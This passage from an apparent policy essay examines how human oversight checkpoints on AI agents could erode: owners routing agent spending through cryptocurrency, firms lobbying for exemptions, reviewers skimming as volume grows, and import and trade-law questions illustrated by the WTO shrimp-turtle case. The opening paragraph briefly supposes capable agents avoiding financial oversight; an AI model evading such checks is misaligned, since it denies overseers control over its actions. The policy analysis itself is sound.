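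Owners could also move to cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most significant purchases still go through the regulated financial system, and that regulators can watch the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. This is convincing as long as agents have to buy from ordinary businesses, but less so if sellers of computing power, for example, accept cryptocurrency and can spend it with their own suppliers. Financial oversight that many can avoid still has some value, because avoiding it takes effort and may attract attention. But determined companies and capable agents are the most likely to avoid it, and they may also be the most dangerous.

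A gate that costs little may also last only until it blocks something valuable. Some gates cost little because they have not yet done so. Suppose a cap on agents' spending costs most businesses nothing but prevents one company from earning an extra $500 million a year. That company has a strong reason to fight the cap, and the public is too scattered to defend it.

Oversight checkpoints may be harder to remove if they also serve other purposes. Banks need payment controls to prevent fraud, and tax authorities rely on company registers, so a company that tried to abolish either would face experienced opponents. It would probably do better to seek an exemption for its own agents, as small American railways do from train crew requirements. Legislators who expect this could make exemptions expire unless renewed and require exempted companies to publish their error records.

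Growth in volume can weaken a review requirement even if nobody lobbies against it. If ten times as many payments exceed the review threshold, reviewers either fall behind or start to skim. Reviewing only the 5,000 largest payments would keep the workload constant, but reviewers would see a smaller share of the risky ones as volume grew.

### Rules on imports

Some checkpoints may prevent enough harm to justify a high cost, yet drive customers to foreign suppliers. Suppose a required human check raises the price of a domestic machine to $145,000, while a foreign one made without the check costs $100,000. The government could charge importers $45,000 per machine, or admit only machines whose makers did an equivalent check.

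The charge would remove the foreign maker's price advantage, but nobody would have checked the imported machine. That might be acceptable if the purpose was to protect domestic reviewers' jobs. To keep dangerous machines out, the government would need to require the check itself and send inspectors to the factory, as the US drug regulator does with foreign drug makers. That regulator can block a factory's products if the owner refuses an inspection.

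Trade law leaves some room for such rules. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles from fishing nets, because the United States had discriminated in applying it. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that allowed different but comparably effective protection. The turtle rule, like a rule requiring a human checkpoint, concerned how a product was made rather than the product itself. A country that wanted to protect its checkpoints would probably have to accept other ways of achieving the same safety, including automated ones, unless it could show that a person was essential.

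Import rules also make a checkpoint more expensive for the rest of the economy, because firms can no longer avoid it by buying abroad. If machines account for a fifth of a furniture maker's costs, paying $145,000 instead of $100,000 for a machine raises those costs by 9%. With an elasticity of substitution of 5 between domestic and foreign furniture, the domestic industry's sales fall by about 35% relative to its foreign rivals'. Furniture makers then have good reason to demand protection of their own, and so do the firms that buy their furniture. A checkpoint in machine-making could therefore lead to demands for protection in most of manufacturing, while one in a restaurant kitchen would not.

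Countries with the same checkpoint could exempt one another's products, which would help more as the group grew. But each member would have an incentive to let its own reviewers skim, so the group would need inspectors who could test how many errors the reviewers in other members' factories caught.
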